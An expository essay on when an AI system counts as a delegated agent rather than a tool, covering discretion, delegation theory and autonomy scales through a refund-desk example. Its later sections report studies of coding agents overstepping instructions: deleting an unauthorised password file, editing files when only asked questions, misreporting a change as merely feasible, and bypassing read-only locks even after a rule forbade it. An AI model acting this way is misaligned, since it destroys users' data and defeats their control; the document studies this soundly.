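# When an AI system counts as a delegated agent rather than a tool

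## What tool, agent and delegation mean

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems in two ways. Some systems carry out steps that people have fixed in advance, or give a result to a person who decides what to do with it. Others receive a task and make choices about it on someone's behalf, such as which supplier to pay or what to offer an angry customer. In everyday speech, the first kind is a "tool" and the second is an "agent". The difference affects who must answer for a choice that turns out badly. If a spreadsheet formula gives the wrong total, people look for whoever wrote the formula or typed in the figures. It is much less obvious who is responsible when a system has picked a course of action that nobody wrote down.

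Sorting systems into tools and agents takes care because "agent" already had several inconsistent technical meanings before anyone applied it to language models (software trained on large amounts of text, which answers written requests in writing). In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Kolt (2025) quotes a British judge, Lord Herschell, who was already complaining about the word in 1897: "no word is more commonly and constantly abused".

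### A refund desk in three versions

A company that sells household goods online could use a *script* to handle refund claims. The script refunds any purchase under $50 that the customer returns within thirty days and rejects every other claim. Managers chose those two limits, and the script only compares claims with them.

The company could instead use a *recommender*, a language model that reads the complaint and the customer's order history and suggests a full refund, a partial one or none. A clerk approves or changes the suggestion before the company issues any refund.

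Or the company could connect a similar model to the payment system, give it a monthly budget and tell it to resolve complaints fairly. This *refund agent* reads the complaints, decides what would be fair in each case and pays the customers itself. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud-computing business already sells customer-service software of this sort. In every version the company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts.

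### Three senses of "agent"

Computer scientists use the word "agent" most loosely. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their widely used textbook on AI, start from the Latin *agere*, to do, and call anything that acts an agent. They expect computer agents also to perceive their surroundings, adapt to change and pursue goals. In computer science, the word usually means a program that runs in a loop, taking in information about its environment, acting on that environment and taking in the result. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, add that an objective steers the loop, and that the developer, the user or both may supply it.

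A program can be an agent in this sense without acting *for* anybody. A chess program reads the board and moves the pieces, but it represents no one. The refund script is arguably an agent too. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers measure agents, describes a long line of "reactive" agents made up of condition–action rules, which respond to each stimulus at once without an internal model of the world. The script's rule for refunding cheap, prompt returns is a condition–action rule.

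Even the companies that sell these systems define "agent" differently. Lassiter and Bent compare two definitions. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which makes a client part of the definition. Anthropic defines them as language models that direct their own processes and use of software tools, without mentioning a client. The confusion has practical effects. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which some users held back from giving an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

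Economists care much less about how an agent works inside. They define an agent as a party whose choices affect a principal, who usually knows less than the agent and cannot watch everything it does. Their standard worry is that the agent has interests of its own. Kolt traces this literature to papers from the 1970s by Stephen Ross and by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who asked what it costs to have someone else manage one's affairs.

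The economists' problem can arise with software even if software has no interests of its own. In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user asks a shopping agent for an item at under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the company that provides the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that the cheaper offer existed. The diverging interest here is the provider's, and the software acts on it. So the economists' account of the problem fits software fairly well, though their remedies may not work. Kolt doubts that paying for good results, the usual remedy with human agents, would change how an AI system goes about its task.

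The legal sense of "agent" is the narrowest. A legal agent agrees to act for a principal under the principal's control, and can bind the principal, for instance by signing a contract. Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that this involves a third party whom the computing sense leaves out, the seller on the other side of the contract, who needs to know who is bound by it. The two disciplines also differ on whose goals an agent pursues. The computer scientists Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, in a 1996 definition that Kolt quotes, describe an autonomous agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda". A legal agent who did that at the principal's expense would breach the duty of loyalty.

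Desai and Riedl argue that software is not an agent in the legal sense, mainly because it cannot consent to the relationship and is not deterred by the threat of penalties, which the law relies on to keep human agents in line. They conclude that agency law can guide the design of AI systems only by analogy. Kolt is more optimistic about what we can learn from the law's concepts, but he also reports an apparent consensus that AI systems are not currently legal agents.

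Something can therefore be an agent in one sense but not in another. Economists treat company directors as a standard example of agents, acting for the shareholders, yet the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law, denies that the relationship is "true agency". A computer scientist and an economist would call the refund agent an agent, but a lawyer would not. The script passes the loosest computing test, but an economist would not count it as an agent, because the managers had already made every choice in it. Riedl and Desai hold that a language model that only produces text cannot by itself act on the world, since a person has to act on its output. In computing terms, the recommender is therefore at most a marginal agent. An economist might still count it as one, depending on how often the clerk disagrees with it.

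The word "tool" is also ambiguous. Kolt writes that AI agents are "not mere tools, but actors", while Desai and Riedl write of the same kind of product that "they are tools". The apparent contradiction comes mostly from what each contrasts tools with. For Kolt, a tool is something a person uses for a narrow task while keeping more or less full control, which excludes a system that plans and carries out a long task. Desai and Riedl contrast tools with people, who can consent, fear punishment and bear liability, so the same system can be a tool in their sense but not in Kolt's.

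Two stricter definitions avoid the dispute. A *tool* is a system whose relevant choices are either fixed by people before it runs or made by its user. A *delegated agent* is a system that makes choices its principal has not specified, on the principal's behalf and under authority that the principal can revoke. Neither definition requires consciousness, consent or legal personality. But the second depends heavily on the idea of delegation, which needs a separate explanation.

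### Delegation as a relationship

Most theories in information systems, the field that studies how organisations use computers, concerned "use", in which a person with a goal picks up a piece of software and applies it. In 2021 Baird and Maruping argued in *The Next Generation of Research on IS Use* that this view treats software as a passive tool, unable to initiate anything or take on responsibility for a result. They thought newer systems had made this assumption false, because these systems can take on tasks with ambiguous requirements, look for the best outcome under uncertainty, and do not always wait for someone to use them. They called such systems "agentic IS artifacts" and proposed that researchers study delegation between a person and a system instead of use.

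(Even "agentic" is a hazard. The psychologist Stanley Milgram, in his work on obedience, used it for the state of a person who carries out someone else's wishes and stops feeling responsible, which is close to the opposite of what software companies mean by it.)

Their framework gives each party, human or artificial, three attributes. *Endowments* are the assets and capabilities the party brings to the task. In 2024, Svensson and Keller's *Agentic Relationship Dynamics in Human-AI Collaboration* applied the framework to students programming with ChatGPT. It counts a model's training data as an endowment, along with the limit on how much text the model can hold in memory at once. *Preferences* are what the party leans towards. A student might weigh the time saved against the risk of faulty code, whereas a model's preferences, such as refusing to write a computer virus, come from training that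 rewards some answers over others. *Roles* are the positions of delegator, who transfers rights and responsibilities for a task, and proxy, who takes them on.

Three mechanisms then govern the transfer, and the refund desk can illustrate them:

- *Appraisal* is one party's assessment of what the other can do. Before connecting the refund agent to the payment system, a manager might run it on last year's complaints and compare its answers with what the clerks decided.
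- *Distribution* is the handing over of rights and responsibilities, either outright or with conditions attached. The company might give the agent every complaint about late delivery and keep complaints about injuries for its staff.
- *Coordination* is what happens afterwards, while the work goes on. The manager watches the refunds, tightens a rule when too many go to the same address, and answers when the agent asks what counts as "damaged".

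Results affect later appraisals, so the company may delegate less after a bad month. Delegation also depends on how complex the task is, whether it can be divided into parts, and whether it requires thinking, digital action or physical action.

Baird and Maruping meant delegation to run both ways, as the words "to and from" in their subtitle indicate. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) summarises the idea as people delegating tasks to systems, and systems delegating sub-decisions and exceptions back to people, as when a refund agent passes a suspicious claim to a clerk. Svensson and Keller found less two-way delegation than the theory would suggest. In their 17 interviews, rights and responsibilities passed only from the student to the model, usually by straight transfer, and the models contributed to coordination only through a few requests for clarification. This is weak evidence against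 two-way delegation, because all the interviewees were second-year students on one Swedish degree programme and they worked with a chatbot and a coding assistant. The researchers also coded only what fitted the framework's existing categories, so the study was unlikely to find anything the framework had left out. It does suggest that whether a system delegates back to people depends on how they set it up.

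The framework shifts attention from what a system *is* to what someone has handed over to it. This seems right, but it covers a very wide range of systems. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026), a paper on AI in financial research, applies the framework to an investor who asks a language model to read a company filing and recommend an action. On this account the model is already more than a passive tool because it has the right to decide how to do the analysis, even though the investor remains free to ignore the recommendation. By that standard, the recommender at the refund desk is also a delegate. Baird and Maruping go further and write that delegation has always been central to how people deal with software. If so, we cannot distinguish a delegated agent from a tool just by asking whether something has been delegated to it.

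*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) defines delegation more narrowly. It leaves out tasks simple enough for an ordinary subroutine, and it counts a hand-over as delegation only if it includes authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. This would rightly exclude the refund script, but it is far from clear that a company can hand accountability to software. Svensson and Keller note that a person can delegate responsibility for carrying out a task to a model, but others will usually still hold that person responsible in the end.

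"Responsibility" can mean accountability, moral responsibility or legal liability. *Accountability* is the duty of a person or body to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences. *Moral responsibility* means deserving blame or praise, and it usually depends on what someone knew and could control. *Legal liability* is an obligation that a court can enforce, most often to pay. If the refund agent turns away a run of honest customers, the head of customer service may be accountable to the board for this even if she set the system up with care and deserves no blame. An engineer who noticed the fault and kept quiet may well deserve blame, even if nobody asks him to explain and no court would order him to pay. The company may owe the customers money regardless of what anyone concludes about her or the engineer.

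None of the three transfers easily to the system itself. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) argues that the difference is one of timing. A human operator knows that today's conduct can affect tomorrow's career, so the prospect of being held accountable encourages care before anything goes wrong. When an AI system makes a mistake, the people around it investigate, apologise and change the settings afterwards. Because this argument is about incentives, it would hold however capable the system became, unless the prospect of consequences could somehow affect how it selects actions.

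### Four criteria

If delegation alone is too broad a test, the line between tool and delegated agent must depend on what a principal hands over and on what terms. Four criteria matter here. *Discretion* consists of the choices about a task that the instructions leave to the system. *Autonomy* is how far the system works without human involvement, which engineers often grade in levels. A *decision right* is recognised authority to settle a particular kind of question for an organisation, and the criterion is who holds it, on paper and in fact. *Self-determination* is the system's ability to set or revise its own goals, not only to choose the means to goals that others have given it.

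Working unattended, having discretion, holding a decision right and setting one's own goals can vary separately, though people tend to assume that a system with more of one has more of the rest. A payroll program may run unattended all night without choosing anything. A model that drafts a speech has wide latitude over the wording, even if a person reads every line before anyone hears it. An official who must grant a licence to every applicant who meets the conditions holds the decision right but has almost no discretion. And a system could work unattended for weeks, choosing its own methods, while pursuing goals that came entirely from its principal.

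## How much of the task the instructions leave open

A manager who writes "refund any purchase under $50 that comes back within thirty days" delegates much less than one who writes "resolve complaints fairly". Falcone and Castelfranchi carefully described this difference in their 1999 paper *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, which sets out a theory of delegation that covers people, programs and any mixture of the two.

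### Open and closed delegation

They call the party that hands over a task the client (here, the principal) and the party that takes it on the contractor. The client delegates by including the contractor's action in its own plan. A task is a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the goal, the state of the world that the action should bring about. Every task has both, even if the client mentions only one. A client who asks for an action wants some result from it, and one who asks for a result needs at least one action to produce it, even if the client doesn't know which. "Post a new kettle to Ms Ortiz" names the action, while "Make sure Ms Ortiz has a working kettle by Friday" names the goal and leaves the action to the contractor.

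In *closed delegation* the client specifies the task completely and expects the contractor only to execute one or more elementary actions. In *open delegation* the client specifies only a result, or an action so complex or abstract that the contractor must work out the details. Most instructions fall in between.

In open delegation, a contractor who must get a working kettle to Ms Ortiz has to look for a way to do it, carry it out, and perhaps choose between several ways. Falcone and Castelfranchi call searching, planning and choosing "meta-actions" because they are actions about other actions. The client delegates these along with the task, whether or not the client has thought about them. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore say that a contractor has *discretion* concerning a task when the client has delegated some decision about it. This definition refers only to what the client has delegated,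 not to the contractor's intelligence or free will.

Instructions may specify what to do but leave open when to do it. "If an order is more than ten days late, offer a voucher" fixes both the condition and the response. "If a customer seems likely to leave us, offer a voucher" fixes the response but leaves the contractor to judge when the condition holds. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat this as a separate kind of open delegation. They also consider it a form of initiative for a contractor to choose when to carry out a task, without an immediate command from the client.

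Then somebody may need to check whether the task succeeded. The client can do this check, give it to the contractor or a third party, or skip it. At the refund desk, the manager might read the payment log, the refund agent might confirm that its own payments arrived, or an auditor might sample them. A company that connects the agent but never assigns anyone to read the log has skipped the check, possibly without noticing.

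For Falcone and Castelfranchi, a contractor has more "autonomy" the less the client specifies, the more decisions the client delegates and the more checks the client gives up. These three factors can vary independently, so it seems better to distinguish them than to combine them under one word.

### Why principals leave things open

Falcone and Castelfranchi think it is often impossible to write instructions that settle everything in advance. Clients sometimes leave a task open to save effort or because they do not have the skill to plan it, but the deeper reason is that the plan depends on local, up-to-date knowledge of the contractor's situation, which they lack. A head of customer service who writes a refund policy in January cannot know that a batch of kettles with faulty switches will go out in March. She can leave some choices to whoever reads the complaints in March, or accept that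 some refunds will be wrong. Falcone and Castelfranchi also hold that delegating to an autonomous agent always leaves something open, since the agent must at least monitor and adjust its own actions as it performs them.

This is a good argument that complete instructions will sometimes produce bad results, but it does not show that open instructions will do better, because that depends on how well the contractor uses what it learns.

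People also leave parts of a task open to a language model simply because they give instructions in ordinary language. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, call discretion over how an agent performs a task "unavoidable" when the whole request may be to fix a piece of code. Some gaps are accidental. *Intelligent AI Delegation* notes, from research on aviation and medicine, that experienced people misjudge what less experienced colleagues know and so give under-specified requests. A manager who has handled complaints for twenty years may never think to write down that a customer who mentions a burn needs a phone call. A vague goal can also suit a principal who would rather not spell out the method.

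Discretion therefore has a drawback. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, the better a contractor is at solving problems and choosing between alternatives, the less passively it obeys, and the more likely it is to deliver something other than exactly what the client expected.

### When help goes beyond the request

Falcone and Castelfranchi classify a contractor's response by how far it departs from the request. Suppose a manager tells the refund agent to refund Ms Ortiz's broken kettle to her card.

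- *Literal help* is exactly what the client asked for. The agent refunds the kettle to the card.
- *Overhelp* goes beyond the request without changing the client's plan. The agent refunds the kettle and adds a voucher.
- *Critical help* achieves the result the client wanted but changes the plan. The card has expired, so the agent pays by bank transfer.
- *Critical overhelp* does both. The agent pays by bank transfer and adds a voucher.
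- *Hyper-critical help* serves an interest that the client had not considered, and neither performs the requested action nor achieves the requested result. The agent notices that this is Ms Ortiz's ninth broken kettle and withholds the money.

*Redefining User Expectations* (2023), which applies the theory to robots, also lists *sub-help*, in which the contractor achieves only part of the goal. For example, the agent might refund half the price because its budget has run out.

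In all these cases the contractor is trying to help, but the client may still object. The change may clash with a part of the plan that the contractor cannot see. For example, the warehouse may have already posted a replacement, so that Ms Ortiz gets both a kettle and her money back. The client may also think that the contractor is wrong about what its action will achieve. Or the contractor may not be entitled to make the change, even if it is a good one. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that such conflicts are especially serious in organisations. They think there is usually no real conflict, because the client expects some initiative and has openly or tacitly allowed for it. A later article, *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001), describes the adjustment of autonomy as "bilateral", meaning that both the client and the contractor can widen or narrow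 the delegation.

Cantucci, Marini and Falcone, in *Effects of Robot’s Adaptive Autonomy on Users Experience in a Museum Scenario*, tested how people react to critical help. At the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome, 84 visitors told a small humanoid robot which artistic period they liked, and the robot put together virtual tours for them. Each visitor took one tour with literal help and one with critical help, in varying order. For literal help, the robot chose the most relevant works from the visitor's stated period. For critical help, it also considered important works from other periods and tried to avoid rooms that were crowded in the simulation. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors rated the tour higher with critical help (3.52 against 3.17) but the robot's behaviour lower (3.48 against 3.82).

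The lower score for the robot's behaviour is weak evidence that people dislike initiative itself, even when they like its results. The question asked visitors how satisfied they were with the robot's choice "compared to the artistic habits" they had expressed. Critical help meant departing from those habits, so a lower score was almost guaranteed. The higher rating for the tour is more informative, though a bad choice in a virtual museum wastes only a few minutes of a visitor's time.

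Mistakes do more damage with coding agents, which read, write and delete files on a programmer's computer. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied runs in which the user makes a harmless request and the agent also does something the user never authorised. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, and another looks old but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted that file.

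Qu and colleagues ran their scenarios with and without a passage that spelled out what the user had agreed to. On matched scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Code never overstepped with the passage and overstepped in 17.1% of runs without it. The researchers worry that agents given the passage merely match its text instead of inferring the limits, which is a problem for a test of judgement. Still, the result is fairly good news for a principal, since it suggests that writing the limits down works. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks across four agent products and five models, but it generates its scenarios to elicit such behaviour, so the figure probably overstates how often this happens in ordinary work.

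Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, took 100 real programming sessions, cut each one partway through and had a language model play the user from there. In one set of trials, the simulated user asked only "how" and "why" questions and never requested a change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra edited files anyway in 6 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 31. When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek's model made the change and reported that it was fully feasible. Some of these edits were trivial. A person rechecked ten of the verdicts and disagreed with three, all of which concerned changes to comments or documents that did not affect how the program ran.

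In another trial by Lim and Neo, the agent needed to edit a file that turned out to be read-only, and the instructions did not explain why. The three models removed or bypassed the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When they added a rule that agents must leave read-only files alone, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still bypassed the lock in 13 sessions. Before the rule, an agent could take the lock for a fault, so clearing it was a use of discretion, though a poor one. Bypassing the lock once the rule was in place was disobedience, which does not give a system more discretion.

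Users complain both about agents that overstep their instructions and about agents that ask too often. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts for failures of delegated agents and found 6,623. In 7.5% of these, the agent had acted outside the task, and in 13.0% it had ignored an explicit instruction. In 1.2%, the agent kept asking when it should have got on with the work. These proportions do not show how common each failure is. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users which failures they had met, the ranking was unrelated to the one from Reddit.

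A principal who cannot list every permitted action might still set limits around them. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope", the set of actions that pass four tests, concerning the meaning of the request, the evidence, the procedure and the institution's rules. The system acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its boundary, and escalates or abstains outside it. Since a system often has to guess whether an action *a* passes, a second version lets it act only if

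Pr(*a* passes all four tests) ≥ α(R(*a*)),

where R(*a*) is the severity of the action and the threshold α never falls as severity rises. A refund agent might need to be 80% sure before paying $20 and 99% sure before paying $2,000. This is sensible, but it relies on the system to estimate those probabilities well. The agents that deleted the password file presumably did not recognise that they were anywhere near a boundary.

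### Fixed workflows and agents that choose their own steps

Anthropic's 2024 guide *Building effective agents* draws a related distinction between *workflows*, in which language models and software tools follow paths a programmer set in code, and *agents*, in which the model directs its own work. One example workflow sorts customers' messages into general questions, refund requests and technical problems, and sends each kind to its own procedure. Agents suit problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take. One of the guide's examples is a customer support agent that can look up orders and issue refunds. The guide advises developers to start with the simplest design that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound.

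Whether a system is a workflow or an agent is a rough and sometimes misleading guide to how much discretion it has. A workflow may run the same five steps every time but use a model in step four to decide what refund would be fair. The programmer has fixed the order of the steps but left the most important question open. An agent might choose which records to consult and in what order, but then pay the amount set by a table. Customers have much more reason to care about the model in the workflow, because its decision determines their refund. To judge a system's discretion, one has to list the choices left to it and ask which of them matter.

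| Choice | Script | Recommender | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which facts count | Fixed: price and return date | Open, within the complaint and order history | Open, within the records it can reach |
| Whether the customer deserves a refund | Fixed by the two limits | Open, as a suggestion | Open |
| How much to refund | Fixed: everything or nothing | Open, as a suggestion | Open, up to the budget |
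| When to pass a case to a person | Fixed: never | Fixed: always | Open, unless a rule settles it |
| How to share out the monthly budget | Does not arise | Does not arise | Open |

The recommender has almost as much latitude as the refund agent in deciding what is fair. The main difference is that a clerk stands between its suggestion and the payment, and how much difference that makes depends on what the clerk does. The last row shows a choice that is easy to overlook, which the managers created by giving the refund agent a budget to limit their losses. If most of the budget is spent by the 20th of the month, the agent can become stingier, keep paying as before until the money runs out, or ask for more. The instruction "Resolve complaints fairly" does not settle whether a customer who complains on the 25th should get less than one who complained on the 3rd.

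### Deciding whether a task needs an agent

If discretion has a price, someone should have to argue for it before buying it. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose that software teams complete an *Agency Justification Record* before they choose a design. A task is a strong candidate for an agent if it meets most of six criteria:

- nobody can reliably lay down the number or order of the steps in advance;
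- the work depends on free text or ambiguous observations, which make fixed rules brittle;
- the system has to act across other systems and not only produce text;
- the agent or a supervisor can see whether the work is going badly before it does harm;
- the team can limit the harm, for example through reversible actions or spending limits;
- the team names, in advance, a measurable improvement that would justify the added complexity.

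Even when a task meets every criterion for using an agent, a team should not build one if a fixed workflow already performs adequately, if nobody can verify the outcomes, or if the actions are irreversible or high-stakes. It also should not use several agents just because the design looks neat.

Arora and colleagues work through two examples. One is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge. A coordinating agent assigns work to three others, which reconcile medication records, deal with insurers and appointments, and draft instructions for the patient. Exceptions are frequent, the evidence includes clinical notes and insurers' letters, and the work spans several computer systems. The team commits itself to a reduction of at least 20% in delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. This system meets all six criteria. The other example is a system that checks proposed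 changes to software against style rules and drafts comments. It is easy to evaluate and its risks are small, but the steps are predictable, the rules are explicit, it only needs to read the code, and the expected gain is slight. It fails four criteria, and Arora and colleagues recommend a simple pipeline around a prompted model instead. So low risk is not enough to justify an agent. (The simpler system would still have some discretion, since the model would choose how to word its comments.)

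The hospital system passes even though discharging a patient is high-stakes, apparently because a companion document, the *Agentic Delegation Policy*, forbids the agents to sign discharge orders, send instructions to patients or change standing medication orders. The test makes sense if it applies only to the actions left to the system, not to the whole task. But then a team could make almost any task pass by reserving the dangerous steps for people, and safety would depend on whether those people really examine what reaches them. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners but have not yet tested the record on real projects. They also give no weights to the six criteria.

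At the refund desk, if the script handles cheap, prompt returns adequately, an agent is ruled out for those and could be justified only by the remaining complaints. These come as free text, and resolving them means acting in the payment system. The budget limits the losses, although money is hard to recover once a customer has it. The agent's decisions are hard to verify because "fair" has no obvious measure. The company could have clerks judge a sample of cases without seeing the agent's decisions, and set beforehand how often the two must agree. If it won't set a figure, it should probably stay with the recommender.

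### Whether a deterministic program can have discretion

One objection is that a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so nothing is left open once it is running. By this reasoning, a refund agent with the randomness in its language model switched off would have no discretion, just like the script. The word "discretion" would then only describe our ignorance of what the program will do.

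Discretion depends on what the principal specified, not on how predictable the agent is. A clerk may be so consistent that her colleagues can predict every refund she will approve, but she still has discretion because the company left the decision to her. Similarly, the instruction "resolve complaints fairly" does not determine how much Ms Ortiz should receive. If the agent settles on $30, its computation selected that figure and no person did, even if it would select the same figure every time.

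Falcone and Castelfranchi argue in a footnote that even a fully specified order of the form "if *q*, then do *x*" leaves the contractor some discretion, because the contractor has to test whether *q* holds, and testing can be a complex job that needs its own plan. This claim may be too broad. It is convincing when *q* is "the kettle is damaged", but much less so when *q* is "the price is under $50". If every comparison of two numbers involves discretion, then a script that checks the price has discretion too, and the term no longer distinguishes agents from tools. A better test is whether two competent people with the same instructions and the same facts could reach different answers without either making a mistake. By this test, judging whether a kettle is damaged can involve discretion, but checking whether $42 is less than $50 does not.

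The reply needs one more restriction, because a system uses discretion only if the instructions leave a choice open and the system itself settles it. Suppose a customer returns two $30 items from a single order, and the managers never decided whether their limit applies to items or to orders. The script will still produce an answer, but it would be strange to say that it used discretion, since a programmer settled the matter when writing the code, knowingly or not.

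This makes some cases hard to classify. A company might derive a scoring formula from its clerks' past decisions and use it to approve refunds. Nobody chose the individual weights, but all of them were set before the system ran. The choices in the formula look like the managers' own if they studied it before adopting it, but the system more closely resembles the refund agent if they switched it on without reading the formula. It is hard to say exactly where the boundary between these cases lies.

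German administrative law draws this kind of line. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. The section only makes sense if discretion comes from what the law leaves open to the authority. If running a decision through a deterministic program removed the discretion, any authority could meet the second condition by automating. The section therefore doesn't support the objection, though it may look as if the legislature had concluded that machines cannot exercise discretion.

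## How much the system does without human approval

The company could change how much people are involved in the refund agent's work without changing its instructions. A clerk might confirm every payment, only payments over $200, or none. These arrangements change the agent's *autonomy*, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. Involvement includes anything from direct control to light supervision.

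Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a fairly weak one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined.

Their definition allows the "user" to be another AI system. If a second model approved every refund, the refund agent would have little autonomy by that definition, even though no person took part. But human involvement is what matters when deciding who is responsible for a refund, so it seems better to treat the two models as one system and ask how much that system does without people.

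### Five roles for the user

Scales of this kind go back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the history from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation to the levels that engineers and regulators now use for self-driving cars.

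Feng and colleagues describe five levels, each named after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with an imagined agent that has the same model, software tools and computer at every level. Each time, the user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022.

- *Operator* (level 1). The user plans the work and calls on the agent for parts of it. The agent may suggest search terms or summarise a report, but it carries out nothing that the user has not requested or approved.
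- *Collaborator* (level 2). The user and the agent plan and work together. The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it, perhaps keeping the data analysis and handing over the reading. The user can take over any of the agent's work at any point.
- *Consultant* (level 3). The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which literature deserves a closer look. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output directly.
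- *Approver* (level 4). The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs something like a password, or is about to do something consequential. The user can list beforehand the actions that need approval.
- *Observer* (level 5). The agent makes every decision. The user can read a log of its activity and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise affect the work.

Before writing up its findings, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, while a level 4 agent would decide on a casual document in bullet points and ask the user to confirm that choice. Feng and colleagues worry that level 4 users will lose interest and approve things without much thought.

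At the refund desk, the clerk who works with the recommender is roughly an operator, since no money moves until the clerk acts. A refund agent that refers suspicious claims to a clerk is at level 4. It would stay there even if the clerk never stepped in, because level 5 requires a design that gives people no way to step in except the off-switch. The levels therefore describe how much human involvement the design calls for or permits, which may differ greatly from how much occurs.

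In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) adapt the levels for self-driving cars into a scale of how much of the work an AI system can do without oversight. A system at A.1 performs a single automated task. At A.3 it performs most tasks alone but needs its principal's input for critical decisions, and at A.5 it performs all tasks without oversight or control. They place a Waymo driverless car at A.4 and ChatGPT-3.5 at A.2.

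A system's rating on a scale like this depends on what counts as its task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, at A.3. The program chooses its moves without oversight, but people have to start and end the games and deal with technical faults. If the task is only to play the game, A.3 looks too low.

The two scales are also hard to translate into each other. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used agents, includes only systems that reach Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3, which it equates with Feng's level 2. But a system at A.3 performs most tasks alone, which sounds more like Feng's level 3, where the agent does most of the work and consults the user. Customers therefore learn very little from an advertisement for a "level 3 agent" unless the company names the scale.

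### Autonomy and the power to act

A system left to run by itself isn't necessarily powerful, though people often assume it is. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only software tool is a calculator. It might run continuously in the background and do huge numbers of calculations without supervision, so it has high autonomy, but it can't do much. Another agent might be able to browse the web, run programs and write documents, but stop regularly for the user's feedback. This agent has less autonomy but can do far more.

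Feng and colleagues call this power "agency", meaning the capacity to form an intention (in a loose sense that can apply to software) and carry it out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call something similar "efficacy". Their grade combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. Simulations rank lowest, settings where the agent works through people rank in the middle, and the physical world ranks highest. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 Anthropic model, here connected to software tools) get the same grade for autonomy. But AlphaGo can affect only a game and gets E.1 for efficacy, while Claude can operate a computer and gets E.3.

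*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the distinction to irreversible actions. Developers determine whether a person must approve an action when they set the agent's autonomy, but whether anyone can reverse it depends on the action itself, including how difficult or expensive that would be. A clerk's approval does not make a $400 payment easier to recover from a dishonest customer. The company could instead hold each payment for a day before releasing it, or give store credit rather than cash. Either change would limit the damage from a bad decision without requiring anyone to approve more refunds.

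### How much autonomy people allow

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people use agents built on the company's models. It used records of whole sessions in Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. For products that other companies connect to its models, Anthropic could see only individual *tool calls*, which are actions such as running a program or sending a message. Claude classified the records because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them.

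Claude Code by default asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them, about 20% of sessions ran on full automatic approval. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, against 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, whether it has finished, has a question or has been cut off.)

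Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving actions in advance to watching the work and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, partly because someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. The figures also don't measure how closely experienced users were watching during the 91% of turns they did not interrupt.

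Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from the other companies' products. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The 73% probably overstates the human involvement visible to Claude, which classified the calls. When the researchers validated its classifications, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. The true share could still be higher than 73%, because customers may check an agent's work at a later stage that Anthropic cannot observe.

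The 0.8% is the share of actions that were irreversible, not the share of tasks that included one. A refund agent might look up sixty records and then make one payment for each case, so less than 2% of its actions would be irreversible even though every case ended in one. Nearly half the tool calls in the sample came from software engineering, where people can test and review the work before they release it, and some of the calls were probably safety tests with no real consequences. The 0.8% is therefore weak evidence about the risk from an agent that pays customers.

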